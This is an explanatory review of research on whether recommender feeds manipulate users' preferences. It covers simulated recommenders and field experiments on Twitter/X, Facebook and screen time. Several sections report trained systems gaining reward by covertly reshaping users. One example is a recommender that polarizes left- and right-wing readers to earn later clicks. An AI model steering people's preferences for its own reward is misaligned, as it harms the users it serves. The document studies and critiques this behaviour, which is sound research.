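Carroll and colleagues also made users choose more predictably in two regions of the circle, both away from where all the users started. A recommender could therefore earn more engagement by moving users into those regions.

A real company can see what people click but not what they prefer, so the researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories to estimate a user's next preference from what the user had seen and chosen so far. They didn't give it the true preferences, but trained it to predict the next choice, using an assumed formula for how preferences lead to choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they had the network estimate a preference, drew a list of items from the new recommender, simulated a choice, added it to the history and repeated these steps. The network's estimates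 were nearly as good as those of a calculation that used the true rules, even when the assumed formula was somewhat wrong.

People's tastes also change by themselves, so a predicted change in preferences isn't necessarily harmful. Ideally, the researchers would have compared each user with someone who could see all the available content and had full control over how their own preferences developed. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so the researchers used a recommender that picks items at random as the baseline, and called the changes that occur under it "natural preference shifts".

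To apply the penalty, they trained recommenders to maximize the sum of three scores. The first is ordinary engagement, based on the user's current preferences. The other two measure how much the same items would have appealed to the user under their initial preferences and under the preferences they would have developed with the random recommender. A recommender therefore gains little by changing users' preferences if they end up clicking on items they would have disliked under either of the other two sets of preferences.

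| Recommender | Engagement | Appeal to initial preferences | Appeal to "natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Looks many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Looks many steps ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender earned 31 percent more engagement than the one-step recommender and drove users into a single region of the circle. The one-step recommender also moved them, but less. With the penalty, the long-term recommender kept users much closer to where they would otherwise have been.

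Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as "slightly lower engagement", but 5.28 is 30 percent less than 7.49, and less than the one-step recommender scored without any penalty. A company that depends on advertising probably wouldn't consider this slight. The winning total of 16.05 shows that the training worked, but not that the users were better off, because the penalized recommenders were trained to raise the sum of the three scores.

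The forecasts matter more than the penalty for detecting influence. The learned network estimated the unpenalized long-term recommender's appeal to natural preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09, but it still ranked the penalized version higher. A company could therefore have used the network to choose between these two recommenders, but would have seriously underestimated how far the unpenalized one had shifted its users' preferences.

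The researchers acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting is like this. The simulation shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

### Later simulations and real data

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes two ways of modeling how preferences change. Researchers can take a model from psychology or the study of how opinions spread, or they can learn one from data, as Carroll and colleagues did. More recently, researchers have also used language models to simulate users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users saw only action and horror films, and after about 20 pages of recommendations they tended to rate those genres higher. The experiment was meant to reproduce a known effect of repeated exposure on people, so the result is evidence that the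 simulated users are realistic in this respect, but it is not new evidence about real users.

People may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. The users in the 2022 simulation are partly attached to their current tastes, but they never ignore recommendations to protect them. If many real people do, the simulation exaggerates how easily a feed can change their preferences.

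Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, used about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test the theory that companies make customers more predictable by making it harder for them to change their tastes. His measure, Barrier-to-Exit, adds up a person's interest in a genre, as inferred from their ratings, while that interest falls from unusually high to unusually low. A higher total is supposed to mean that the person had to do more to show the recommender that their taste had changed.

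The barrier rose significantly over the twenty years. But Rystrøm could calculate it only for users whose tastes changed, 50,626 of about 15 million, so anyone whose tastes had become completely stuck would be missing. The data also contain ratings but not recommendations, and they include no comparison group that shopped without a recommender. The rise is compatible with the theory but could have other causes.

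A randomized experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform gives stronger evidence about cause. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a spring 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, the platform ranked these videos higher between one and five in the morning, until one had appeared in the user's feed. In a sample of 200,000 people, the group with the boosted videos used the platform 14.75 percent more late at night than the control group, and 2.18 percent more overall. The effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

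The platform had publicly presented the campaign as a way to reduce late-night use, so this is a real case of a feed influencing people in the opposite direction from the campaign's stated aim. Luo and colleagues think that many users already liked celebrity videos and that the recommender had been showing them too few. The recommender learned from clicks on the reminders, then showed more of these videos. On this account, it learned users' existing preferences rather than changing them.

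But the clicks might look much the same if the reminders had given some people a new taste for celebrity videos. Telling the two apart would require a measure of each person's tastes from before the campaign, one that didn't depend on what the recommender had already shown them. The same problem affects the 2022 method, which estimates preferences from choices. None of these studies checks that method's forecasts against real people.

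### Paths through the user

A simulation takes a lot of work, so it would be useful to know in advance which systems have an incentive to influence people. One tool for this is the causal influence diagram. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies it to feeds. Squares in the diagram stand for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world, and diamonds for rewards. Arrows show what affects what.

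In the simplest diagram of a feed, a recommendation affects the record of what the user has clicked, and that record determines the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the diagram needs another circle for interests that the record doesn't capture. Two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because his friends were in the pictures. Their records would be identical, but only the first student would be likely to click on an article about the federal government. Since reading can change people's interests, the diagram also needs an arrow from each recommendation to that circle.

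This creates a second path from recommendation to reward, which runs through the user's interests and then their later clicks. A system has an instrumental control incentive on anything that lies on a path from its decisions to its reward, so this feed has one on its users' interests.

The diagram shows that influencing the user could affect the reward, but not whether it would increase the reward. In the invented example, the path exists whether the feed maximizes clicks over three steps or thirty, but changing the user increases total clicks only over thirty. Nearly every recommender that learns from clicks over time will have such a path, so an investigator learns little about a particular company by finding one.

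Kasirzadeh and Evans call "user tampering" learnable when influencing users would raise the system's reward. A system may still not learn to do it, so they say that a system exploits user tampering only if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. This comparison is close to what the explanatory condition requires, but it does not establish whether the influence is bad for the user.

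In the simulation, a recommender offered a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation assumed, based on research on polarization, that articles from the opposing side make left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own. With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session trying out left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, although these got few clicks, and spent the second half showing left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrist users, whom it couldn't polarize, it mostly recommended what they already liked.

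The recommender took the detour through opposing articles only with users whom it would change, and not with centrists, which is good evidence that the change explains the detour. The detour earned surprisingly little more reward than a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly settled on the polarizing strategy anyway. The small difference also means that a company could sometimes give up such a strategy with little loss of reward, if it knew to look for an alternative.

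### How retraining can reward long-term influence

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* why training a recommender to look only one step ahead may not be enough to keep it from learning to change its users' preferences. They call an incentive present if some behavior would improve the system's performance, revealed if the system would learn that behavior given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system behaves that way. Looking only one step ahead is supposed to keep the incentive to influence future users hidden, meaning present but not revealed.

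The test was a simple game in which a learner could cooperate or defect at each step. Defecting raised the immediate reward by half a point but lowered the next reward by one point. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

The researchers then added an outer loop, called population-based training, which ran many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and made small random changes to every learner's training settings. With large populations, the learners now often cooperated. Each still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored better because they benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so the outer loop copied them.

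The same thing could happen with the provocative items. Suppose a company runs many one-step recommenders for ten steps and keeps those that get the most clicks on the last step. Any that happened to show provocative items early on would score 0.5 on that step, while the others would score 0.3. By this measure, recommenders that change the user score higher from the fourth step, one step sooner than if the company had counted total clicks. No recommender planned this, and the staff only kept the versions that performed best. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Krueger and two co-authors) suggests that ordinary retraining and tuning might push recommenders toward long-term manipulation in this way.

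Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and people who don't like what they see use the service less. The outer loop made the recommender better at predicting clicks, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. It sped up the turnover of readers too, and a single type of reader usually came to dominate. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly, so a company might not see the problem in an early, weak version of its system.

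As one remedy, they kept moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment would benefit the next learner to arrive. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender. They also point out that removing an incentive to change people doesn't stop a system from changing them by accident.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger (2023) ask which of these systems should count as manipulative. They describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems differ, and find a difficulty with each.

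The first axis is incentives. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people and never act on it. Manipulation is also possible without an incentive, since a network with random settings could, with extremely low probability, treat people in the most manipulative way possible. Incentives are also hard to diagram reliably, because someone has to decide where a person's beliefs end and their preferences begin, and the system may not divide the world that way.

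Requiring intent would exclude systems that change users' preferences only by chance. The four authors say that a system has intent if we can understand it as engaging in "a reasoning or planning process" about how its behavior affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* describes this as a purely behavioral notion that doesn't depend on how the system computes its outputs. Using it doesn't imply that software has a mind. A recommender that shows one provocative item while exploring at random has no intent in this sense, but one that reliably shows three in a row to users whose preferences it can change might.

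One promising test is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether its behavior adapts. In the invented example, we could retrain the recommender on simulated users whose preferences never change. If it then recommends only neutral items, its earlier choices depended on changing users' preferences. Other proposals require showing that the system foresaw the result, which is hard for software with no explicit model of the world. Nobody agrees on how much evidence of planning is enough.

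The outer loop makes the concept of intent even harder to apply. None of Krueger's one-step learners plans for the future, so a test of any one of them alone could easily find no intent. The adaptation happens through the whole process of retraining and selection, and a test of that process would have to include the employees who decide which version to keep.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. But people can be unaware of many things, including that a recommender exists, how it works or what the company trained it to do, and it isn't clear which of these matter. Researchers can't just ask people whether a feed has changed them, because the question encourages them to say yes. The four authors still think that manipulation probably has to be covert, because they see an influence that people know about as persuasion if they accept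 it and coercion if they don't. On this view, open guilt trips like the one Janice gave in to wouldn't count as manipulation.

The last axis is harm. Under one definition the paper discusses, an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. To apply this to a feed, we have to say what would have happened without the feed.

### The choice of baseline

The simplest baseline is the person's initial preferences, but it is a poor one because it treats every change as suspect, including changes that come from learning the news. Carroll and his co-authors list several alternatives: random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. These can lead to different conclusions, and choosing between them is partly a value judgment. If people would have become more polarized without the feed, a penalty for departing from their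 natural shifts would also penalize the feed for preventing that polarization.

A random feed isn't neutral either. If most of the videos on a platform are about football, most random recommendations will be too. The supply also depends on the existing recommender, because people make what it promotes. If a company gave one percent of its users a random feed, they would see a random selection of videos that people had made to suit its current ranking. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a related problem with A/B tests. When a company tries a new recommender on a small share of users, the old one still shapes most of what people watch and make, so the results can differ from what would happen if everyone got the new one.

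Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives for a system that can change people, and they find fault with all of them. The natural-shift objective measures success by the preferences people would have had if left alone. It gives the system no reason to help people develop further than they would have by themselves, and the system can still push them in a direction they will regret. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. Left alone, he would keep the ambition and do nothing about it. A system with the natural-shift objective will therefore push him into poetry and keep him there.

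One of their own proposals would allow influence only if every version of the person that could result would think it at least as good as doing nothing. This rule is safe, but so restrictive that in several of their examples the only strategy it allows is doing nothing.

Teaching is the hardest case for all these methods. A program that uses reinforcement learning to choose math exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without one. Its influence diagram has the same path through the person as the diagram for a recommender feed. If a student came to love algebra, the 2022 method would record a departure from how the student would have developed with random exercises. Counting all intentional influence on people as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed, would make the program's ordinary teaching count as manipulation.

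More detailed modeling won't solve this, because an analysis of rewards and transitions can show that a system gains by changing someone, but not whether the change is bad. In another example from the 2024 paper, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points when it first shows him conspiracy theories, because he hates them, and gains 100 at every later step, because by then he loves them. Its total is positive from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. The provocative items in the invented example could just as well be operas, which many people dislike until they have heard a few.

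The math program is different because at least some of its students asked to learn math. This suggests asking people what kind of influence they want. The 2023 paper gives the example of Facebook asking its users how much time they would like to spend on the site next month. It also suggests asking people afterward whether they approve of how they have changed.

The second question isn't enough, since Bob will approve once he believes the conspiracy theories. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) accepts that AI systems will inevitably shape people's preferences and proposes limits on how they do it. One is that people should endorse what happened to them, judging by the preferences they end up with, which Bob does. Another is that a system shouldn't create lasting conflict between someone's immediate wants and their longer-term goals, commitments and values. This might rule out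 what happened to Bob if his new interest damages his marriage or his work, but not if he has stopped caring about them.

Asking users only in advance has the opposite weakness, because someone who has never heard an opera may say they don't want to. Asking both before and afterward, and investigating when the answers disagree, would be more informative. But platforms have a commercial reason not to ask in advance, because many users might say they want to spend less time there than they do now.

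## Comparing Twitter's engagement ranking with what users say they want

Outside researchers can ask users what they want, even though platforms may prefer not to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this on Twitter in February 2023, a few months before the company renamed it X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan had also worked on the simulated recommender, but this study used real users and Twitter's real ranking.

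Milli and colleagues compared how well two Twitter feeds served users' stated preferences, meaning what people say they want when asked. Twitter suited this comparison because it offered both feeds to every user. The default feed ranked tweets using predictions of what the user would do with them. In April 2023 it used ten predictions, including whether the user would retweet, reply, or linger on the tweet for at least two minutes. The other feed showed the newest tweets from accounts the user followed.

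### Twenty tweets and a survey

The researchers recruited 806 American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and use Twitter at least a few times a week. Each installed a browser extension that hid the page while it copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They left out advertisements.

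Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. Milli and colleagues report in a preprint of the paper, first posted in 2023, that an average of 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds, and that the survey took about half an hour and paid $10. For every tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how strongly they felt each emotion themselves. If they considered the tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter, answering "yes", "no" or "indifferent".

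Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the opposing political side got more engagement, but their data were correlational and they couldn't tell what the platforms' algorithms contributed. People who enjoy such posts may follow accounts that write them. The Twitter audit deals with this problem by comparing two feeds for the same person, since the chronological feed already reflects whom that person follows.

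The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations of users' averages for the chronological feed.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 | |
| Reader's feelings about opponents | −0.17 | |
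| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 | |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If users' averages follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means a typical user's ranked feed was angrier than about 68 percent of chronological feeds. The differences in satisfaction are smaller. People liked the ranked feed very slightly more overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

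Readers felt a little happier (0.12) after seeing the ranked feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings partly on whether people come back.

The hostility figure is hard to interpret because it includes attacks on both the reader's own side and the reader's opponents. The researchers also counted every nonpolitical tweet as free of hostility, so the ranked feed could have scored higher just by showing more political tweets, even if those tweets were no more hostile. The figures for anger among political tweets alone don't have this second problem.

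Readers may also have misjudged what a tweet's author felt, especially when they disagreed with the author. As a check, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 answer the questions about the tweets themselves, and the results were broadly similar. The participants were younger than American Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. Rating twenty tweets one by one is also very different from scrolling past them.

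### Ranking by the answers

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranked feed, and it made readers happier.

Some of that improvement was bound to happen because the same person said how a tweet made them feel and whether they wanted more like it in the same sitting. The tweets they wanted would tend to be the ones that cheered them up. Nobody used the new feed, and the researchers had only about twenty tweets to choose from, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement.

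The drop in hostility was also one-sided. It came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common as in Twitter's ranking, and the two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side. One variant broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring those that weren't hostile to the other side. It greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side, but using this rule requires someone to decide that hostility is bad, which the users hadn't said.

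### Switching the ranking off

The audit recorded people's reactions immediately after they saw each tweet. To learn whether a ranking has lasting effects, researchers have to change what people see for weeks or months. A team led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan did this on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta, which owns both. They moved some consenting users to a chronological feed for three months and left a control group on the usual ranking.

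In *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), the project team reports that people with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform. On Facebook they saw 43 percent fewer uncivil posts, but 15 percent more political content and 69 percent more content from untrustworthy sources. The chronological feed did not significantly change their political knowledge, their views on issues, or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other one.

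Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published. But Meta controlled the baseline ranking and changed it during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election, some meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and his colleagues did not report these changes in their paper.

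In a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24 percent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They conclude that the changes may account for a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage.

A rough calculation suggests how large that part could be. If the chronological feed had 69 percent more untrustworthy content, the ranked feed had about 41 percent less. Undoing a 24 percent drop for the whole experiment would still leave the ranked feed with about 22 percent less, roughly half the original difference. The estimate is only illustrative, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, the emergency changes did not cover the whole experiment, and a surge of false stories after the election may have hidden some of the changes' effect.

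The dispute also affects how to interpret the null results on attitudes. The experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranking that Meta had made unusually cautious for part of the time, so the results don't show what Facebook's usual ranking does. Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies…*, had already complained that people were reading the results as clearing social media of responsibility for divisive content. The project's leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they didn't know why attitudes hadn't changed. Three months may have been too short, or the platforms may already have had their full effect.

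### Switching it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could examine that last possibility because some people on X had chosen the chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, they randomly assigned active American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76 percent had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the researchers could study what happens when people start using the ranking as well as when they stop.

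Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes, as on Facebook, but switching the other way did. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2 percent of those who moved to the ranked one considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and they gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. On an index of all these attitudes, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization, party allegiance or wellbeing.

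The group that stopped using the ranked feed was about three times as large as the group that started, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the null result for stopping. Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organizations. People who started using it began following more conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds after they returned to chronological order. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

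Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen a chronological feed differ from those who kept the default, for instance in how much control they want, and react differently to the same posts. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

If the explanation about following is right, comparing the ranked and chronological feeds in the Twitter audit would understate the ranking's effect. Many participants probably found some of the accounts they followed through the ranked feed, so their chronological feeds already contained some of its influence. Milli and colleagues mention this limitation, and the X experiment suggests that it can be large within two months.

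Even so, a change in people's opinions isn't evidence of manipulation. Someone who reads more conservative posts may come across good arguments for stricter immigration policy. The experiment measured what views people ended up with, but not whether they reasoned well in forming them.

Changing only one kind of post makes it easier to tell what causes an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed. The researchers removed no posts, and participants could not tell that any had moved. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer toward the other party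 and those who saw more felt cooler, by an average of about two points on a 100-point scale, according to Northeastern University. The effect is small, but it took only ten days of reordering, and it shows that hostile posts can affect how people feel about their opponents, even though swapping one whole feed for another did not change those feelings.

### Exploited impulses or unreliable answers

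Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, but the audit found that they liked that feed's political tweets less. One possible explanation is that the ranking exploits impulses people would rather not have, such as the urge to keep reading something infuriating.

Users might instead have given misleading answers. Economists often trust what people do over what they say, because survey answers may not predict behavior and may reflect what people think the researchers want to hear. A general tendency to answer "yes" too often would not bias the comparison, since it would affect both feeds equally, but reluctance to admit enjoying angry tweets would, because the ranked feed had more of them.

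One of the audit's results counts against this. People who wanted to seem fair-minded would presumably have said they didn't want to see attacks on their opponents. But when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by people's answers, those attacks were about as common as before, so participants seem to have been fairly frank about at least one unflattering preference.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, provide better evidence because they recorded some of what people did. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts those users followed. They compared each person's ranking of values with the values in those posts, the values X's algorithm promoted,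 and the values in the posts people responded to. They expressed each comparison as a correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship.

Posts from followed accounts matched people's stated values moderately well (0.30), but what the algorithm promoted conflicted slightly with those values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

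People's likes and reposts correlated with their stated values (0.22 to 0.41), which would be odd if they had invented respectable values for the survey. Reposts are public, though, so a wish to look good could influence both reposts and survey answers. Replies matched stated values much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues therefore suggest a loop in which people reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts.

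The evidence for the loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8 percent, or about 65, were replies. They acknowledge that the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment.

The loop also doesn't require anyone to act on impulse. A nurse who sees a false claim about vaccines may think carefully before correcting it. She doesn't regret her reply, but the ranking wrongly counts it as a sign that she wants more such posts. A man who can't stop himself from arguing with strangers would produce the same gap between engagement and stated preference, but only his case looks like an exploited weakness.

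A gap could arise even without any engagement, if Twitter showed people tweets they didn't want because it wrongly predicted that they might respond. The ranking would then simply be bad at predicting engagement. Milli and colleagues didn't record whether participants clicked on, replied to or lingered over the tweets in the survey, but some of Twitter's predictions must have been wrong.

### Applying the explanatory condition and the endorsement test

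The explanatory condition requires that the feed show certain tweets partly because they tend to influence people in the relevant way. The audit supports part of this. Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and the resulting feeds were angrier than the same people's chronological feeds, plausibly because anger gets engagement. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) cites social psychology research showing that negative events and emotions affect people disproportionately.

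To test the link, X could stop counting predicted replies and see whether the angry tweets fell in the ranking. Without such a test, other causes can't be ruled out. Milli and colleagues cite a news report, published during the first days of their study, that Elon Musk had created a system to show people his tweets first. Such a system would put tweets in the feed regardless of how readers respond to them.

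Hostile posts may not be necessary for engagement. Milli and colleagues note that in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, moving such posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with a feed that demoted the most prolific posters and likely toxic posts, which cut people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. These results don't show that X's ranking fails the explanatory condition. A ranking that scores each post separately can promote a hostile post because it is predicted to draw replies, even if people would have responded just as often to whatever took its place.

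The audit provides less evidence on whether the influence was bad in a sense like Barnhill's. Participants reported feeling angrier, but some of the tweets may have been about things that deserved anger. The audit didn't assess whether the anger was justified, and a survey of readers probably couldn't.

Tarsney's endorsement test fits the evidence better because it relies on people's own judgment. The survey asked people to consider each tweet outside the feed, which is closer to his semi-ideal conditions than a click is. If we treat their answers as a rough substitute for what they would endorse, the ranked feed as a whole barely passes when compared with the chronological one, and its selection of political tweets fails.

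The substitute is rough because participants had a minute or two for each tweet and learned nothing about whether it was accurate or why Twitter had chosen it. Someone might want to see a rumor until she finds out that it is false. Tarsney's test also depends on whether an influence moves people toward choices they would regard as worse, and the audit didn't measure any choices. For a closer version, researchers could randomly vary the ranking, record what people read and replied to, and ask them about it the next day after giving them the facts. They would also have to ask about the time people spent, since someone can be glad to have seen every tweet and still wish she had closed the feed an hour earlier.

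## Experiments that measure unwanted social media use

Economists can estimate how much of people's time on social media is unwanted by comparing the time they spend with the time they would choose in advance. Suppose a woman decides at breakfast to spend 20 minutes on Instagram that evening, then stays for an hour. Economists would call this a self-control problem and count the extra 40 minutes as unwanted. This method relies on her own judgment of how long is too long, and she doesn't have to rate individual posts, as participants in the Twitter audit did.

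Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) built a randomized experiment around this comparison in *Digital Addiction*. They define addiction as self-control problems combined with habit, where habit means that using something now makes people want more of it later. Habit alone needn't be harmful, since people who take up running often come to want to run more, and most of them are glad. But habit makes a lapse in self-control worse, because an extra hour tonight leads to extra time next week.

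### A bonus and a time limit

In spring 2020, the three economists recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the study's subject. The 1,933 people in the final sample installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants had been spending an average of 153 minutes a day on these.

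For three weeks, Allcott and colleagues offered a random quarter of the participants about $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps, up to $150. Separately, a random 60 percent received a tool for setting daily time limits on any app. A new limit took effect only the next day, so people had to choose it before they were tempted. When their time ran out, some could extend the limit at once, some had to wait between two and twenty minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. The researchers encouraged people to set limits that matched the screen time they had called ideal, but didn't pay them to do so.

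In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, while it lasted. After the payments stopped, people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. If they had no habit, they would have gone straight back to their old level of use.

People's choice to set limits is evidence about their self-control, because someone who always did what she had planned would have no use for them. Of the people offered the tool, 89 percent at some point set a limit that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks of the study. Their use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

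People partly understood their own weakness. The control group underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their past use. Participants also predicted quite accurately that the effect of the bonus would outlast the payments. But those who knew a bonus was coming hardly cut down early to prepare for it, so they seem to have known about the habit without acting on that knowledge.

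### From 22 minutes to 48

To estimate how much use comes from weak self-control in the long run, Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model. Let *u(x)* be what *x* hours on the apps are worth to someone who is judging in advance. When the time comes, she acts as if those hours were worth

*u(x) + γx*

where γ (gamma) is temptation, an extra appeal per hour that she feels only in the moment. The bonus shows how many dollars an hour it takes to change people's behavior. A price of $2.50 removed 56 minutes a day, and the limits removed about 24 minutes in their first three weeks. If use falls in a straight line as the price rises, the temptation must be worth a little over 40 percent of $2.50, or $1.09 an hour.

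Habit then enlarges the effect. By the model's estimates, each extra minute of use leads directly to about half a minute of extra use in later periods, which leads to more use in turn. The 24 minutes therefore grow to 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + ..., which approaches 48 minutes a day. This is 31 percent of the original 153 minutes, and is the source of the claim that self-control problems cause about a third of social media use.

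The calculation assumes that habits fade at a constant rate, that the limits removed temptation completely, and that they did nothing else. Allcott and colleagues consider the second assumption cautious because many people could extend their limits, so the true temptation may have been stronger. Most of their alternative calculations give larger figures. They also report that the effect of the limits shrank slightly over time, whereas the model predicts that it would grow as people's habits weakened. People may have lost motivation, or habits may respond differently to limits than to money. Allcott and colleagues directly observed a reduction of 16 percent, and the rest of the 31 percent depends on the model.

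People also differ widely from this average. By the same model, self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for roughly a quarter of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Participants spent about half of the time that the limits saved on other apps on the same phone.

In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that the participants were adults with an average age of 34, that the study took place at the start of the pandemic, and that short videos have since become far more popular. They expect that offering people limits without guiding them through the choice would have had a smaller effect. But weighting the sample to resemble the American population raises the estimate. An earlier, smaller experiment by the economist Ruru Hoong compared people's actual screen time with what they predicted and what they considered ideal.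 It also found signs of substantial self-control problems.

The evidence that using the apps less makes people happier is weaker. The bonus raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. It didn't significantly change happiness, satisfaction with life, anxiety or depression. In a 2025 study led by Allcott, deactivating Facebook or Instagram for five additional weeks raised a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations, according to the brief. Overuse also doesn't mean that people would be better off without the apps, because they can overuse something they still value a good deal. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from weak self-control at $4.62 per person over three weeks.

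### How a longer session can be a worse one

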